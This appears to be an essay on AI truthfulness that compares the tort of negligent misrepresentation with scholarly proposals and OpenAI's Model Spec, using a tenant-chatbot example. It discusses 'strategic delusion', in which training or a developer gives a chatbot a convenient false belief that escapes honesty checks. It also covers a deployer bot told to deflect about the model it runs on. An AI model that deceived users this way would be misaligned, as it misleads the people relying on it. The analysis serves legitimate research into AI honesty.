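The most developed proposal is older than ChatGPT. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that people often run together. Writing S for any statement, they define them as follows:

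- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))

A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest system states only what it believes. An honest system is also truthful if all its beliefs are true, but if some are false, it can make false statements without being dishonest. A system that never states anything meets both definitions, so a developer has to aim for usefulness too.

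Evans and colleagues think honesty would not be enough by itself as a standard, although it is the main thing people ask of each other and all that *Derry v Peek* required of the tramway directors. To check honesty, an inspector has to know what a system believes, and nobody can reliably establish that for every kind of model. A developer who wanted its system to lie could build one so opaque that the word "belief" hardly applied to it. Responsibility could also be hard to assign among the parts of a large system. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company that has arguably lied to the public even though its spokesperson sincerely repeated something that only her colleagues knew was false.

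The most original objection from Evans and colleagues is about training. Suppose landlords pay for a tenancy chatbot, and its developer rewards answers that persuade tenants to stay longer but penalises the chatbot for saying anything it does not believe. The chatbot could score well on both counts by coming to believe, falsely, that tenants owe three months' notice, and telling them so. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and no honesty check would detect it. They add that a developer could instil the false belief on purpose.

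Lord Herschell covered part of this problem when he held that a speaker who deliberately shuts his eyes to the facts has no honest belief. But training can give an AI a convenient false belief without anyone deliberately ignoring the facts. A negligence standard covers sincere errors because it examines the grounds for the belief. Evans and colleagues leave belief out and compare the statement with the facts.

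### The two-stage test for a negligent falsehood

No AI system can always be right, and the people who judge it will not always know the truth. Scholars therefore propose that AI systems be required to avoid negligent falsehoods. Evaluators would first decide whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false and, if so, whether an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this.

At the first stage, evaluators may use everything now known, including facts discovered after the statement. The acceptable risk of error depends on the subject and on how confidently the system made the statement. Even if "one month" was 60% likely to be right, it could still fail because the chatbot stated it as settled fact.

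At the second stage, evaluators may not use hindsight. They count only the information that the system had or could easily have obtained, and they hold the developer responsible for any information it should have supplied. The judges in the Esso case likewise distinguished what the company should have known from what nobody could have expected.

Evaluators also judge a system by the abilities of contemporary AI in general rather than by its own, because otherwise a company could excuse errors by deploying a weak model. Similarly, the objective standard in negligence does not excuse an adviser who does his best but is incompetent.

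Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to decide what contemporary AI could have recognised, one of which is to consider what similar systems would have said in the same position. In their example, an AI system that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems would have said something much closer to the truth about the same hats, and "I don't know" counts as closer to the truth.

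Under the other approach, evaluators score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. For a clear factual claim, the score is the probability that the claim is true. The evaluators also train a group of benchmark systems to predict such scores. A statement is a negligent falsehood only if the evaluators and the benchmark both score it below a set threshold.

In the tenant's case, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and evaluators who have read the local statute give the answer "one month" a score of 0.02. If the benchmark systems give it 0.10, the answer is a negligent falsehood. If they give it 0.90, perhaps because the legislature changed the notice period last week and no public source has caught up, the answer is still false but not negligent.

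Statements of probability are an exception. If a chatbot says there is a 40% chance that the period is one month, when the evaluators' estimate is 5% and the benchmark's is 70%, its statement is not negligent because it is closer to the truth than the benchmark.

Under either method, the standard rises as the technology improves, because evaluators keep updating the systems they use for comparison. An error that was excusable for GPT-3, the main example in *Truthful AI*, could be negligent for a current model. Courts also raise the standard of care in negligence law as better methods become normal, but they do so case by case and often years late.

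The scores depend on an opinion similar to a judge's opinion of what was reasonable, although they look more exact. Evans and colleagues say that the benchmark systems should have just enough computing resources to make the comparison fair. Somebody has to decide whether a fair benchmark for a free chatbot may search the web for two seconds or two minutes, and that choice could decide the result for the tenant's question.

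### When every system makes the same mistake

The hat-seller test fails if all the sellers exaggerate. Evans and colleagues recognise that systems in one trade may face the same incentives and so make the same false claims, and that a new trade may have only one system. They propose that evaluators build their own comparison system, but admit that doing this for many trades could be expensive.

Errors can also spread without any bad incentive. If most housing blogs say "one month", every model trained on them may repeat it. The score method offers some protection against this because its benchmark is supposed to include the best methods for producing true statements. A benchmark system that reads the statute will give "one month" a low score even if no chatbot on the market checks the statute. The hat-seller method measures what AI companies usually do, so it could miss an error they all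 share.

In negligence law, usual practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but a judge can still find that a whole trade has been careless. The Hangzhou court's industry benchmark stayed closer to usual practice. A shared error should be excused only when nobody could have found it with reasonable effort.

### The rule for unconfident claims

Evaluators will often not know what is true. Evans and colleagues give the example of whether minimum wage laws reduce employment, on which informed people disagree. They would penalise an overconfident answer in either direction and allow any answer that is suitably unconfident. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost everyone, including almost every scientist, disagrees.

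An unconfident claim differs from a statement of probability. Their example is a system that says it has weighed all the evidence and concluded that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. That sentence expresses uncertainty about whether God exists but high confidence in the number, so it gives the listener no reason to look elsewhere. For the tenant, "I think it's one month, but I'm not sure about your area" is more useful than a bare "80%" because it prompts her to check.

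This rule is close to Lord Reid's second course, in which a speaker answers but makes clear that he has not given the question careful thought. But it is more lenient toward speakers than the majority's reasoning in *Omnicare*, under which "we believe" can still mislead if the speaker made no proper inquiry. Evans and colleagues hold that less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent. A chatbot that said "probably one month" when it could have looked up the period in seconds might satisfy their rule but still fail to take reasonable care in obtaining information.

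These scholars foresee that developers might add caveats to everything, as companies do with terms of service. They expect users to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly, because then the caveats show which answers are doubtful. But this preference could also lead developers to drop necessary caveats, since users who dislike caveats will dislike those too.

### No harm, reliance or intent

Evans and colleagues drop three requirements that are common in laws against false statements: intent, harm and reliance. They drop intent because it is unclear what an AI system intends. They drop harm because tracing a statement's effects is expensive and some people never find out they were deceived. They also drop reliance, since evaluators do not consider how any particular listener reacted.

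An evaluator could therefore find a negligent falsehood in two of the earlier cases if the AI of the time should have recognised the error. Liang lost in Hangzhou partly because he could not prove that the false claim about a campus had caused him any loss, and the journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI* did not believe what ChatGPT had told him, but neither fact would matter to an evaluator. The warnings ChatGPT gave in that conversation, which the Georgia court relied on, would still matter because they bear on how confident its answer was.

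The standard also settles the choice between judging a company's process and judging its chatbot's answer, which Wills found awkward for the tort. It applies to the answer, so a chatbot can commit a negligent falsehood even after thorough testing, and one that repeats an official error has probably not committed one, even if it was never tested.

These changes make enforcement cheaper but leave the tenant without her $600. *Truthful AI* discusses certification before a system's release, rulings on disputed statements after release, and sanctions that rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood, none of which would compensate her. Such a standard could exist alongside the tort, and a finding of negligent falsehood might serve as evidence of carelessness in her lawsuit, but she would still have to prove reliance and loss.

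The standard is weaker than the tort in one respect, because the Canadian test covers misleading statements as well as untrue ones. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they think this goal is too vague for a first standard. They would also almost always let a system stay silent. A chatbot that told the tenant of three years only about the rule for short tenancies would therefore meet their standard.

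"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that users protect themselves through "truthfulness amplification", which means asking the system follow-up questions about its answers. A user might ask whether she would change her mind after researching the topic for a day, or whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading. If the system avoids negligent falsehoods in its replies, it will have to reveal any problem with its earlier answers. But this only helps users who suspect a problem before they act on the first answer.

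It also needs a system that does not defend its mistakes the way the Hangzhou chatbot did. Evans and colleagues propose a test for this. Evaluators would look for questions that a system answers wrongly, ask it related questions, and require it to concede when shown contrary evidence.

Whole AI systems need separate measures from individual statements. Average accuracy could let many half-truths outweigh one outright falsehood, so scholars have suggested giving each statement a penalty of (1 − accuracy)^a. If a is 1, two statements with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one with an accuracy of 0. If a is 3, it takes eight statements with an accuracy of 0.5 to count as much.

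Calibration is not enough either. A system that assigns 90% confidence to nine obvious truths and one obvious falsehood is perfectly calibrated over the ten. If the falsehood earns the system's owner money, such as telling a tenant about an invented penalty for leaving a flat early, the nine truths help win the tenant's trust.

### Who judges the evaluators

A standard of truth requires someone to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that this power could be abused, citing the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint evaluators who share its politics. Later evaluators might then treat the early rulings as precedents, or use AI systems that passed under those rulings to judge new ones, so the original bias could last for decades.

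Scholars suggest several protections. Evaluators should go back to the evidence instead of deferring to past rulings, and should mark many decisions as provisional. An AI system should be free to say that the official view is wrong, provided it identifies that view as the official one. Having several evaluating bodies would make it harder to capture all of them, but more likely that at least one is captured. The rule for unconfident claims is probably the most effective protection, because a captured body could then suppress only confident statements.

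Courts already have some of these protections. A judge rules on a disputed statement only after someone brings a claim and both sides present evidence, and the ruling can be overturned on appeal. The finding that Mrs Smith's chimneys were unsafe settled her case but did not oblige anyone else to believe it. However, courts examine very few statements. An evaluating body that checked millions would catch far more errors, but people would also have far more reason to try to capture it.

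### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that false statements that cause no loss a court could measure may do the most damage in the long run. They call this problem "careless speech", by which they mean an answer to a factual question that an average user would take as authoritative but that has at least one of several defects. It may contain a factual error, leave out vital context, or draw on only one of several schools of thought. It may also give no sign of uncertainty, cite no sources, cite sources that do not support it, or summarise its sources wrongly.

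Several of these defects would fit the tort well. Missing context amounts to a half-truth, and a missing sign of uncertainty is a failure in communicating information. However, Wachter and colleagues focus on the effects on shared knowledge and set aside individual users' losses, which they think existing law already deals with.

Wachter and colleagues give the Scots-language Wikipedia as an example. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up English words one at a time and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people who could recognize the errors read the entries. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and when Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reply in Scots in January 2024, it wrote English in a comic accent. They expect such errors to be harder to spot in fluent models' output, and each new generation of models to be trained on the errors of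 the last. They also expect minority accounts of history to fade, because a model tends to repeat the accounts that are most common in its training data.

They then look for a duty in European law that would cover this, and find a gap. Human rights law mostly binds public bodies. Duties to be truthful exist for particular activities, such as advertising, research and teaching, but seldom for private companies in general. The EU's rules for online platforms mainly concern material that other people post, while a chatbot's provider generates its own. The law has rules for reference websites and for professional advisers, but few for a general-purpose chatbot, which combines features of both.

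The most promising precedent they find is German. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the chairman of a food supplement company after Google's autocomplete had added "fraud" and "Scientology" to searches for his name. Google argued in effect that its program only reflected what other people had typed. The court replied that users expect the suggestions to have some connection with the person, and that Google's own program had made the link. Google did not have to filter suggestions in advance, but once it knew of a violation, it had to prevent a repeat.

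A similar duty for a chatbot company would begin when it received the first complaint. It would have helped users who asked the Hangzhou chatbot about the same university after Liang did. But Wachter and colleagues accept that the chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. No one could sue on that basis over a one-sided account of history.

Some scholars propose a new legal duty on AI providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to draw on diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they make their models truthful, and involve the public in decisions about contentious subjects. No single body, public or private, would have the final say on what is true.

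The proposal's main weakness is its breadth. Wachter and colleagues say that language models inevitably produce careless speech, and that reasonable observers can disagree about whether a given answer is careless. A duty to minimise careless speech therefore gives a company little idea of when it has done enough. Diverse sources also don't help with a question that has one correct answer, such as the length of a tenant's notice period when the statute sets it at two months.

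### Could the tort reach harm to shared knowledge?

Whether negligent misrepresentation works as a remedy for AI errors depends on how the harm is spread. If one wrong answer costs 50,000 tenants $600 each, each has a loss that the tort covers. If an error costs 200,000 people $3 each, they lose as much in total as 1,000 of those tenants, but nobody will sue over $3. A group action could combine the claims, though each member may still have to show that they relied on the answer.

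Negligent misrepresentation does not cover the decline of shared knowledge. If a million people come to think that Scots is misspelt English, Scots speakers are harmed, but none of them relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. However far courts relaxed the rules on duty and disclaimers, there would be no claimant. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to environmental damage, which governments mostly control through regulators because the victims are too scattered to sue. A public authority could test models and order corrections without waiting for someone to suffer a loss.

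The tort might still help indirectly. A developer that improves its search tools in response to legal claims over its answers on tenancy law will probably improve its answers about history too. But liability could also lead developers to focus on subjects where users have money at stake. A company that worried only about lawsuits would have no reason to improve its Scots, for example.

### Epistemic metadata and the user's share of the blame

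Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, returns to individual losses and uses negligent misrepresentation directly. The article is mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but part of it covers people who follow an AI system's advice. That part starts from the duty the law places on a professional who relies on a specialist, such as a doctor who reads a radiologist's report. Yao calls this a duty to cross-examine. The doctor must use her own judgement, notice obvious errors and ask questions when the report is unclear.

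She can do that only if the specialist discloses how certain the report is and what it is based on. Yao would therefore require developers to supply "epistemic metadata" with any recommendation that someone might rely on for an important decision. The metadata would include signs of uncertainty, confidence scores, sources, and warnings about subjects on which the model had little training data. A developer that presents a wrong answer with false certainty has in effect committed negligent misrepresentation. If the developer supplies the metadata and the user ignores it, the user bears at least part of the blame.

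Yao applies this to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT invented, and had continued to defend them. If the interface presented the invented cases as retrieved ones, without giving sources or prompting the lawyers to verify them, the developer might share liability. If it labelled them as unverified text and told the lawyers to check a legal database, the lawyers are mainly at fault. The judge did not need to decide which had happened, because he was disciplining the lawyers and nobody had sued OpenAI.

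The proposal helps claimants in practice because a court would only have to decide whether the developer built certain features into the product, not whether the model's output was reasonable. Yao would also require companies to keep tamper-evident records of each conversation, and would let judges draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing. The tenant could then prove what the chatbot had shown her without paying an expert to reconstruct it.

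The scheme suits a letting agent well. If a chatbot tells him "one month" and adds that it has not checked the local statute, he knows which statute that is and how to read it. Yao cites prescription drug cases in which a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient separately. By analogy, if the agent passes on the answer without checking it, he is the one the tenant should blame.

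The scheme works less well when the tenant asks the chatbot herself. Suppose a line under the answer reads "Confidence 0.62. Source: housing blog. Low coverage: local statutes." She doesn't know whether 0.62 is low for a question like hers, whether the blog is reliable, or what "coverage" means. The developer has supplied every item on the list, but she sees no instruction not to give one month's notice, so she gives it. On a strict reading of the proposal, she has ignored the safeguards and shares the blame.

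A duty to cross-examine a chatbot's answers assumes that the user can judge them independently. Doctors and lawyers have that judgement, and their clients pay them partly to use it. The tenant went to the chatbot because she had none. The decision in *Smith v Eric S Bush* depended on what a buyer of a modest house could realistically do with a warning, rather than on whether her documents contained one.

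She could use the same facts if the chatbot put them in plain words, such as "I haven't checked the rule where you live, but your local housing authority's website will have it." A fair version of Yao's rule would shift blame to a user only if someone with her knowledge could have understood the warning and acted on it. A court would then have to judge the wording as well as whether a feature was present, which would make the proposal somewhat less simple.

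Providing sources alone would not be enough, because a link shows users where to check a statement but gives them no reason to check it. In *Moffatt*, the airline was held liable even though its chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy.

Dividing the blame also raises a legal difficulty. Yao treats a user who ignores a clear warning as comparatively negligent, which would normally reduce her damages. But carelessness in relying on a statement may defeat the claim completely, a question the court in *ESCA* left open. The tenant could do better under Yao's rule than under present law in some states. Yao also concedes that nobody has tested the proposal on ordinary users, and that displays of uncertainty might overload them instead of helping them.

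### Legal rules as a target for alignment

The proposals above would all bind companies, even when they describe how a system should speak. A newer group of scholars would build legal rules into the systems themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. One of the main ideas in this work is to design AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, whether or not those rules apply to AI. A system that markets a product would avoid fraudulent claims, and one that helps with medical diagnosis would meet the appropriate legal standard of care.

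The case for using law rests largely on legitimacy. Companies write most of the rules that their models now follow, often with little public input, while legislatures and courts make law in public and can be held to account for it. Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as only a lower bound on good behaviour, and they do not want it to replace the regulation of companies. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the related point that AI agents' actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agents' legal status.

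Negligent misrepresentation suits this approach better than many legal rules because its objective standard of care does not depend on concepts such as intent, which Kolt and colleagues warn may not carry over to AI systems.

Other parts of the tort are harder to apply to a chatbot. Reliance and loss occur after the chatbot has answered, so it can only estimate them. It can still follow the duty to take care in obtaining and communicating information, and take more care where the user seems likely to act on the answer and has much to lose. A developer would also have to decide which human the chatbot should resemble. A friend, a letting agent and a solicitor would owe a tenant very different amounts of care when giving the same answer, and a general-purpose chatbot may sound like any of them.

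The law also varies from place to place. Kolt and colleagues list options for which law a developer could follow, including the law where the user, the developer or the servers are located. They suggest that systems could use location data and regularly updated legal databases to determine which rules apply. A chatbot needs much the same information to answer the tenant's question. If it does not know where she lives, it has good reason to ask before giving a figure.

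A more serious risk is that a developer trains a model to avoid liability instead of to take care. A model that learned only from the result of *Hedley Byrne* would put a disclaimer on every answer, which would comply with the law between businesses but wouldn't make the model more honest. Training should aim for the conduct that judges expect of a careful speaker and leave out the defences that happen to protect a careless one.

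Some scholars look to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly to AI. It argues that duties of loyalty should be among the tools used to align AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and the disclosure that goes with it.

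A duty of loyalty would require more than accuracy. If the tenant's chatbot earned a commission on each lease renewal, it could tell her truthfully how to renew without mentioning the commission. A loyal adviser would have to disclose it. Ordinary negligence law would seldom require disclosure unless the omission made something else the chatbot said misleading.

A conflict can also arise between the user and the business that deploys the chatbot. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. If a letting agency told its chatbot to say "three months" when the correct answer under the law was two, such a system would refuse. Carelessness is harder to refuse because the agency gives no unlawful order, and may only tell the chatbot to keep answers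 short and never send customers to another website. The chatbot has to decide whether it can follow that instruction and still warn the tenant that it has not checked the rule.

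## Developers' honesty rules compared with the legal test

AI companies have written their own rules for how a model should speak, and some cover instructions like the letting agency's. Askell and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), summed up the aim for an AI assistant as being helpful, honest and harmless. Developers' current documents are much longer, partly because they also have to cover what honesty requires when a model is unsure, or when the business deploying it would prefer it to keep quiet.

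Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list of rules. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that holds high standards of honesty and uses judgement in real situations. It also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which must never conflict with the constitution. This reliance on judgement resembles the way judges use "reasonable care", because that phrase gives little guidance until someone applies it to a case.

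OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is easier to compare with the tort because it sets out specific rules and illustrates them with good and bad answers. It also gives each rule a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its adjustable instructions, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, if a user asks for a realistic pirate voice, the model may set aside the guideline against swearing even though no one mentioned swearing.

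### OpenAI's rules on honesty and doubt

OpenAI's rule against lying covers intentionally untrue statements ("lying by commission"). It also covers "lying by omission", which means keeping back a fact on purpose when the user would see the matter quite differently if they knew it. The model should volunteer anything about its knowledge, confidence or actions that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and mention possible side effects of its advice. It may not tell white lies. For example, if a user who cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the model should not say it is sure she will.

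A related rule forbids the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by concealing relevant facts or by emphasising some and leaving out others. A chatbot that listed only the advantages of renewing a lease, to get the tenant to stay, would break this rule even if everything on the list were true.

Under a separate guideline, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and should take more care as its uncertainty and the consequences of an error grow. OpenAI ranks possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The model should normally express doubt in everyday words such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date", and give percentages only on request. It should also round figures it is unsure of. In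 one example, an answer that 127 species of large animals died out in the last ice age counts as a violation, while "over 100" is acceptable. Justice Kagan made much the same point in *Omnicare* with her example of an exact count of televisions in a warehouse.

When a model isn't confident enough in an answer, it should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. For example, if a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web rather than recite an old census figure from memory.

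OpenAI also tells models to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers and reminders that they are AI, because these waste time and can seem condescending. If a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, a model violates the rules by saying only that it is not a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on the user's goals. In the preferred answer, the model also declines to give direct advice, but it adds that most people do better with broad index funds than with individual shares, and it offers to look up analysts' reports. On legal, medical and financial questions, the model should give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, and add a short disclaimer or suggest professional help where appropriate.

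OpenAI has kept adjusting this balance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to one of its models reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". An August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification about premises matters for a tenant who mistakenly writes, "Since I only owe one month's notice, please draft the letter." She has not asked how long the period is, so a model that only drafts the letter would not correct her mistake.

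### Where each standard is stricter

The table compares the tort with the October 2025 text of OpenAI's rules.

| Point | Negligent misrepresentation | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | It does not excuse a speaker who failed to take reasonable care | A sincere mistake is not a lie, but other rules cover errors and doubt |
| Care in finding out | The speaker must check what a reasonable person in that position would check | The model should use a tool, hedge or admit doubt when it lacks confidence |
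| Confidence expressed | It must not suggest a better basis than the speaker has | It should reflect the model's doubt and the stakes, without needless hedging |
| Disclosure | A speaker may usually stay silent but must not tell half-truths | The model should volunteer surprising or consequential information |
| The user's likely reliance | The speaker must have had reason to foresee it, and it must be reasonable | The model should consider how doubt would affect the user's behaviour |
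| Harm | The listener must have suffered a loss | A false answer breaks the rules even if it harms nobody |
| Who answers for a failure | A court can order the company to compensate the listener | OpenAI tries to correct the model or revises its rules |

The rule against lying resembles deceit more than negligence because it requires intent. If a chatbot tells the tenant only the rule for short tenancies because it missed the one for long tenancies, it has not lied by omission, but negligent misrepresentation can cover the careless half-truth. OpenAI deals with carelessness mainly through its rules on accuracy and uncertainty, and the uncertainty rule is only a guideline. A model might drop its hedge when a user says "just give me the number." A careful human adviser would probably shorten the warning for a client in a hurry, but keep it if the client could lose $600.

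The accuracy rule first requires all factual claims to be correct, which no model can achieve and which is closer to a warranty than to reasonable care. The practical instruction that follows is weaker than negligence in one respect, because it applies only when the model lacks confidence, so a model that is wrongly certain is not prompted to check. In negligence, a judge asks whether a reasonable speaker would have checked, however certain the defendant felt. Esso was careless to repeat its forecast no matter how much its manager trusted the figure. The Paraguay example partly closes this gap by treating the likely age of information as a reason to search. A developer could go further and have its model look up any rule that varies from place to place and where a mistake would have serious consequences, even when the model is confident.

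Courts applying the tort also look more closely at what a particular listener will do. OpenAI considers the user's behaviour when it tells models to hedge, but adds that users should not rely solely on a model's answer to legal, medical or financial questions. It also notes that ChatGPT carries a general disclaimer asking people to check important facts. The judges in *Smith v Eric S Bush* were more interested in what buyers actually did with such advice. On their approach, a tenant who says she is about to post her letter needs the warning in the first sentence, while one preparing questions for her lawyer will probably hear the correct period before she acts. A model can pick up clues like these from the conversation, although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the model rarely knows a user's full situation or what other safeguards exist.

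The developer's rules call for much more disclosure than the legal test does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is angry about missed promotions wants help with a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The model has a stored memory that the user is saving for a home, so it should first point out that quitting without another job could delay the purchase. Someone asked to type the letter would have no legal duty to mention that. Under the same rules, a chatbot that gives the tenant the correct notice period might also need to warn her that she may not be able to withdraw her notice if she loses the new flat.

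OpenAI's rules also apply when nobody suffers a loss. Under them, a wrong date for a battle is an error even if the user was only curious. Unnecessary warnings are faults too, whereas a speaker who worries only about being sued has little reason to leave them out.

OpenAI's ranking of results also differs from negligence by placing a hedged wrong answer below no answer. Under a negligence standard, "One month is common, but I haven't checked the rule where you live" could be a careful answer even if the period turns out to be two months. It could also help the tenant more than silence would, because it tells her what to check. The ranking depends on whether an answer proves right, which the model has no way to determine when it answers, so it doesn't settle how much doubt should lead to a hedge.

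The rules give users no compensation when a model breaks them. OpenAI says that if training accidentally produces behaviour inconsistent with the Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the behaviour or the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models comply. But OpenAI cautions that its current models do not follow the Model Spec perfectly, and that the document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. The tenant would therefore struggle to argue that OpenAI had promised her a model that follows every rule. She might still use the document as evidence that the company knew people needed warnings on legal questions.

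### When the deployer wants the model to keep quiet

OpenAI's rule against lying is a default that a deployer can override with an explicit instruction, though context alone can't override it. In OpenAI's example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. It tells the bot to say that it doesn't know what it runs on, or to deflect. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers it, the approved answer is that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI says that models should follow such instructions "without trying to police the truth", and that a business that uses them to mislead people may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

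A court would judge Fred's answer differently. The company knows what the bot runs on, so its instruction produces a deliberate falsehood, and the company could not claim an honest mistake. A customer who paid for Fred because he believed the company had built its own model might have a claim for deceit. It would be no defence that the bot followed instructions, since the company wrote them.

A deployer can restrict a model's answers without deceiving users. If a deployer tells a model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. The model should not follow the instruction silently if that would mislead the user, unless the deployer has explicitly marked it as confidential.

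A model can easily be honest while following the letting agency's instruction to keep answers short and never send customers to another website. It could say, "Probably one month, but I haven't checked your local rule." An explicit order never to express doubt would be harder to follow honestly. It would override the guideline on hedging, but not necessarily the separate rule on accuracy, which the model could still follow by looking up the period or declining to give one. If the agency also ordered the model to state a figure the agency knew was wrong, that explicit instruction would override the rule against lying, unless one of OpenAI's higher rules, such as those against breaking the law, prevented it.

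The developer's rules therefore give the tenant more protection in ChatGPT, and the tort gives more on a letting agency's website. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and has promised never to use its own instructions there to intentionally compromise objectivity, but a claim against the developer of a general chatbot is harder to win. On a letting agency's website, the agency can change more of the model's defaults, but the tenant has a better claim.

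### The tenant's answer under four standards

Suppose the chatbot could have searched the web but did not, and never asked the tenant where she lived. It told her "one month" without a hedge, and a general notice under the chat window said the chatbot could make mistakes.

Under the standard for deceit, the company is not liable, because nobody there knew about the answer or intended it to mislead her. The model's own honesty is less certain. Lord Herschell also counted recklessness about the truth as fraud. If a person thought there was only a 20% chance that the period was one month, but said "one month" because a figure was expected, they would be stating something they did not believe. A model that did the equivalent would fail a similar test, if it makes sense to speak of its beliefs. The verdict would also change if the chatbot had added "I've checked the statute" without running a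 search. That would be a false statement about its own work, similar to the pretence of knowledge that Cardozo described in *Ultramares*.

The chatbot did not take reasonable care under the negligence standard, because a careful adviser would have asked where the tenant lived or warned her that the period varies. The conclusion would be different if she had named her town and the official housing website had wrongly listed the period as one month. Even where the chatbot was careless, a court might not order the company to pay. Her claim could fail because the company owed her no duty of care, because of the notice under the chat window, or because she was a letting agent who should have known where to look. It could also fail on causation. If she had already signed a lease on a new flat starting in a month, a correct answer would not have saved her the $600, because she would have owed rent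 on both flats anyway.

The answer is probably also a negligent falsehood under the standard proposed by Evans and colleagues, meaning a statement that an AI could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. The chatbot could not know that the notice period was two months without knowing where she lived, but a current model can recognise that notice periods vary by location. The same official error would probably excuse the answer here too, and so would a clear hedge. It makes no difference whether she posted the letter or lost any money.

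Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot did not lie, since nothing suggests that it intended to mislead her. It still broke the guideline on uncertainty, because a warning could have changed what she did and saved her hundreds of dollars. It also gave a wrong answer when it could have searched for the right one. The missing hedge would be easier to excuse if she had asked for one number and no explanation, or if the deployer had explicitly banned hedging, but the wrong figure would not. Under negligence law, neither instruction would necessarily excuse a careless answer, though her request might make it less reasonable for her to rely on the reply.

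### Should developers borrow from the tort?

OpenAI already uses something like a lawyer's method. It calls "be honest" a good value but an incomplete decision procedure. It compares its approach to a constitution that needs case law, because general principles cannot anticipate every situation. Many of its examples cover hard questions where acceptable and unacceptable answers are close together.

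Judges have been producing examples of this kind for more than a century. Their cases have an advantage over invented ones because someone claims to have lost money, and opposing lawyers have every reason to look for weaknesses in each other's account. The cases also show that small differences matter. For example, one valuer owed a duty to the buyer of a modest home, but another owed none to a man buying a flat to let.

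A developer could turn these disputes into tests. One test, adapted from the Esso case, might have a chatbot help a café owner forecast her sales. Three messages later, she mentions that the council has made her move the entrance to a back street. A careful model would revise the forecast without being asked. Few rules about lying would lead a developer to test for this, because the original forecast was honest and reasonable.

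But judges also considered the effects of liability, not just how people ought to speak. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo limited the auditors' liability because he feared claims from an unlimited number of lenders. That limit protects auditors and perhaps the supply of audits, but it doesn't justify less care when more people will read an audit. If anything, a statement that could mislead fifty lenders deserves more checking than one that could mislead a single lender. A model trained to copy the pattern of liability might instead learn to be less careful with statements that reach more people.

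One reply is that a developer could keep only the legal rules whose reasons would still hold if nobody could sue. The developer could discard rules based on the fear of unlimited claims but keep part of the reasoning in *Steel v NRAM*, because a speaker has less need to warn someone who already has the facts and understands them. The developer could also drop disclaimers of liability, although a model should still disclose the doubts behind them.

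This sorting is difficult. Courts worry about unlimited liability partly because speakers who fear being sued withhold useful information, and an overcautious chatbot can do the same harm without the threat of a lawsuit. The cases also leave a gap, because judges who find that a speaker owed no duty often don't need to decide what a careful speaker would have said. The judges in *Hedley Byrne* never decided whether the bank had been careless, and the court in *Winter* did not say how thoroughly a publisher should check a mushroom guide. Case law is therefore least helpful on information offered to the whole public, which many chatbot answers resemble.

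Another objection is that a company that has trained its model to take reasonable care may see no reason to make it volunteer useful information or correct harmless errors. Kolt and colleagues answer that legal compliance should be only a lower bound. A legal minimum also has the benefit that a company cannot lower the standard of care a court applies, whereas it can relax its own rules. OpenAI, for example, lists the ability to revise the Model Spec as one of its criteria for success.

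If a developer's test gives full marks to any answer that a court would accept, training will not favour better answers, even if the developer calls the legal standard a minimum. In the tenant's case, a test could give some credit for a clear hedge, more for finding the correct notice period, and more again for warning her that she may not be able to withdraw her notice.

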